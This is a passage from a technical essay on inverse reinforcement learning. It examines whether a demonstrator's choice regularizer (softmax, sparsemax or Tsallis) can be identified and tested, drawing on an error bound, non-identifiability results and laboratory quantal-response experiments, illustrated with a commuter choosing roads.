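E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) E[KL(π*‖π̃)]

where θ* and π* are the true parameters and policy, and θ̃ and π̃ are the estimated parameters and the assumed policy. Improving the model of the demonstrator then tightens the bound on the reward error. Skalse and Abate object that the squared distance can be large for equivalent rewards and small for opposite ones, that the analysis assumes away the ambiguity from shaping, and that Hong and colleagues do not establish when the concavity condition holds.

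The condition also excludes sparsemax, whether the demonstrator uses it or the analyst assumes it, because sparsemax can assign zero probability, which has no finite logarithm. If the analyst assumes sparsemax and the commuter takes a road with zero probability under that model, the divergence is infinite and the bound is vacuous.

In the experiments on three grid worlds, the simulated demonstrator either underestimated a 30% chance of slipping in an unintended direction or cared too little about the future. In Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing pad, the simulated demonstrators misjudged the power of their engines or had not finished learning. Reward errors stayed small when policy errors were small. Hong and colleagues also pooled games from ten people, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity, and trained a policy to imitate them. The estimate of the landing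 pad's position improved as they moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards this policy.

This is encouraging for analysts who can make their model more accurate. It does not show which changes would do that, because the experiment moved the model directly towards a known human policy. None of the experiments varied the regularizer.

*Human irrationality* (2021) tested reward inference with wrong models of the demonstrator, in random MDPs and a simulated driving task. Assuming Boltzmann rationality when the demonstrator was irrational in some other way made the inferred reward much less accurate. Inference was often much better when the model had the right type of irrationality, even with the wrong parameter. The paper studied types such as short-sightedness rather than alternative regularizers, but its results agree with the error formula, in which a wrong regularizer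 strength only rescales the reward while a wrong shape distorts it.

### Why a good fit cannot choose the regularizer

If the reward is unrestricted, an analyst cannot identify the demonstrator's regularizer by trying several and keeping the one that fits best. Under any differentiable, strictly convex regularizer, the closed-form reward makes any policy that uses every action exactly optimal, so these regularizers all fit equally well, even with more demonstrations.

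An action probability of exactly zero would rule out a steep regularizer, but finite data can only show that an action was never observed. If a commuter never takes the third road in 1,000 mornings, the probability of taking it is probably below 0.3%, and a softmax commuter who dislikes that road enough would produce the same data.

Economists have studied the reverse problem in laboratory games, where the experimenter sets the payoffs and the noise in players' choices is unknown. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced quantal response equilibrium, in which each player responds to the others with noisy choices that favour better actions. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortacsu and Kosenok (2008) proved that if the distribution of the random payoff shocks that produce this noise is unrestricted, some distribution fits any behaviour in any such game exactly,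 provided that every action has positive probability. This remains true if the shocks must be independent across actions, or if every action's shock must have the same distribution.

To illustrate their construction for two actions, suppose road A is worth 0.5 less than road B, and a commuter takes A on 90% of mornings. B has no shock, while A has a shock of +0.75 with probability 0.9 and −6.75 with probability 0.1, which averages zero. With the shock added, A is worth more than B on exactly 90% of mornings. Haile and colleagues conclude that a good fit in a single game is uninformative, however many times people play it, unless the analyst restricts the shocks beforehand.

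They contrast this with a result by Berry (1994), who fixed the shocks and left the payoffs free. For any choice probabilities, there is then some set of average payoffs that fits them. Inverse reinforcement learning likewise fixes the shocks and leaves the payoffs free. Behaviour in one environment can determine the payoffs given the shocks, or constrain the shocks given the payoffs, but cannot determine both.

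Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make the same point about planners, their term for any rule that turns rewards into actions. For every policy and every reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, even if only by ignoring the reward. Using a result by Everitt and colleagues, they add that without assumptions about the planner, whatever a machine does will have at least half the worst possible regret under some reward that fits the observed behavior.

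A preference for simple explanations does not rescue the inference. Armstrong and Mindermann identify three explanations that are about as simple as the policy itself:

- The person has no preferences and a planner that always outputs this policy.
- The person is greedy and gets a reward for each action they in fact take.
- The person is perverse, and always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward under the opposite reward function.

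They argue that the explanation people would find reasonable, in which the person has real goals and particular biases, is more complex than any of these. Watching the person in more environments would not help, because a planner can be an arbitrary rule that covers all of them. They conclude that the analyst needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that cannot come from observation alone.

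Assuming a convex policy regularizer Ω excludes the perverse planner, because raising an action's value then never lowers its probability. If the reference policy is unconstrained, the first explanation is still possible, since a commuter with zero reward and a reference policy equal to the observed one behaves the same way. The second explanation resembles the closed-form reward, under which every state has the same value and the future never matters. If the analyst also assumes that Ω is symmetric and the same in every environment, the remaining question is the shape of one function, which data can reveal under the right conditions.

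### Testing with known rewards

When the values of the actions are known, the first-order conditions turn into a test. For an additive regularizer with cost function c, the ratio

( c′(p₁) − c′(p₂) ) / ( c′(p₂) − c′(p₃) )

must equal the ratio of the two value gaps, whatever the strength. For the commuter's roads it should be 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. The softmax policy gives 0.33 under Shannon entropy, 0.84 under q = 2 and 0.20 under q = ½. An analyst who knows the values can therefore reject two of the three. If the index q is itself free, a choice among three roads has just enough information to estimate q and τ, and a fourth road is necessary to test whether any Tsallis regularizer is right.

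The test needs more data when the regularizer's strength τ is adjustable, because the wrong regularizer can then fit the data almost as well as the right one. Suppose a sparsemax commuter has the known values (1, 0.5, −1). If the analyst fixes τ at 1 for both models, sparsemax's log-likelihood advantage over softmax grows by about 0.118 per morning on average. If τ is free, softmax fits best at τ ≈ 0.41, where its policy is (0.768, 0.227, 0.006), and the advantage drops to 0.0072 per morning. After 1,000 mornings, the data would then typically favour sparsemax by a likelihood ratio of about 1,300. For a softmax commuter, softmax's advantage over the best sparsemax model is similar, at 0.0075 per morning.

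Restricting the class of rewards can also make the regularizer testable. If the roads take 10, 15 and 30 minutes and the reward depends only on time, falling at a constant rate per minute, the analyst knows the ratio of the reward gaps without knowing that rate, and the test needs only the ratio. But the conclusion depends on the restriction being correct. An analyst who wrongly assumes sparsemax for the softmax commuter infers that the first 5 extra minutes lower the reward by 0.226 and the next 15 by only 0.271. This could mean that the regularizer is wrong, or that people mind further delay less once they are late.

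Choosing the wrong regularizer matters less when time is the only feature. The softmax learner's earlier estimate was 0.244 per minute and the true weight is 0.1, but the estimate still ranks every route by its average travel time. With a second feature, such as tolls, the wrong regularizer could have distorted the trade-off between the two.

### Testing with several environments

If the rewards are unknown but stay the same when the options change, the analyst can fit them in one setting and check them in another. Suppose the analyst knows the softmax commuter's three-road policy well, and the first road then closes. The commuter takes the second road rather than the third on 82% of mornings, whereas a reward fitted under the sparsemax assumption predicts 64%. Over thirty mornings, this difference is about two and a half standard errors.

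Closing the third road instead would barely help. The commuter would take the first road on 62.2% of mornings and the sparsemax model predicts 61.3%, so telling them apart equally well would take about 16,000 mornings. An experimenter should therefore remove the popular option, because the commuter must then choose between the roads whose inferred gap differs most between the two models.

The bus offers a cleaner test because, under any symmetric, differentiable and strictly convex regularizer, a commuter with two options takes each half the time exactly when they have equal value. The experimenter can vary how often the bus follows the first road until the commuter splits evenly between the bus and the second road. For the commuter's true values, this happens when the bus follows the first road 75% of the time. The analyst can compare that figure with the one each regularizer implies from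 the three-road policy. For the softmax commuter, the implied figures are 75% under Shannon entropy, 54% under q = 2 and 83% under q = ½. The method assumes that the commuter values the bus at its average reward and knows how often it takes each route.

For sequential problems, an analyst can test other regularizers by generalizing the two-demonstrator equations that Rolland and colleagues used to recover the reward under Shannon entropy. The analyst puts the closed-form rewards for the candidate regularizer into the equations and checks whether any pair of value functions satisfies them all. In the earlier city example with 300 equations, if the rank condition holds, the value functions can account for only 199 independent differences between the two rewards, which leaves 101 conditions for the regularizer to meet. The right regularizer meets all 101, but a wrong one generally won't because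 its error changes with the policy.

The equations can stay consistent even when the assumed regularizer is wrong, because a wrong strength multiplies both rewards by the same factor and a reference policy that both demonstrators share adds the same term to both. The equations can also fail because the transition law or discount factor is wrong, or because the two demonstrators want different things. With finite data, the analyst has to judge whether they fail by more than sampling error. The policies must also give every action positive probability, because unused actions yield only inequalities.

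### Evidence from laboratory games

Experiments with known payments come closest to these conditions. Haile and colleagues describe a literature in which softmax quantal response, with one adjustable strength, often fits people's choices much better than exact equilibrium play. This is evidence for noisy choice over perfect choice, but it is little evidence about the form of the noise. In games with more than two actions per player, the softmax version can be quite restrictive, because changing the strength traces out only a curve through the possible policies.

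It has also failed in some games. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) could not fit their data with a single strength for both players, and proposed a separate one for each. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2003) rejected independent, identically distributed shocks in a game with unequal payoffs, but fit the data after adding a parameter for risk aversion. The payments in that game were known, but how much the players valued them was not, so a poor fit that seemed to come from assuming the wrong noise could equally have come from assuming the wrong reward.

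*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) responds to Haile and colleagues by directly restricting how choice probabilities depend on payoffs, which makes the theory testable again. One restriction is that every action has positive probability, so the framework excludes sparsemax by assumption and cannot be used to test it.

Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, tested whether choices across several games could come from any single convex function, without specifying which. If the payoffs are x in one game and y in another, and the choice probabilities are p and p′, every such function implies

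Σ ( x(a) − y(a) ) ( p(a) − p′(a) ) ≥ 0

When payoffs change, choices must on balance move towards the actions whose payoffs improved. Similar inequalities link longer cycles of games. The data came from generalized matching pennies, a game with unequal prizes in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ.

The pooled data violated the inequalities, but Melo and colleagues could not reject them for over half of the individual subjects. Differences between people's regularizers alone cannot explain the pooled result. If everyone faces the same payoffs and follows the gradient of some convex function, their average choices follow the gradient of the average of those functions, which is also convex. The violation could arise if people valued the prizes differently or changed their approach between games. The individual tests may have missed real violations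 because one person's choices are a small sample.

This experiment cannot distinguish softmax from sparsemax, because both policies are gradients of convex functions and satisfy every inequality. Hong and colleagues did not compare the two on their human data. A direct comparison would need to allow for slips. Someone who presses the wrong button once in a hundred tries will eventually choose every option, and a strict sparsemax model would fail for that reason alone. If both models included a small rate of random slips, the comparison would depend on how choice probabilities fall as options get worse. Removing the most popular option partway through would make the models' predictions easier to distinguish.
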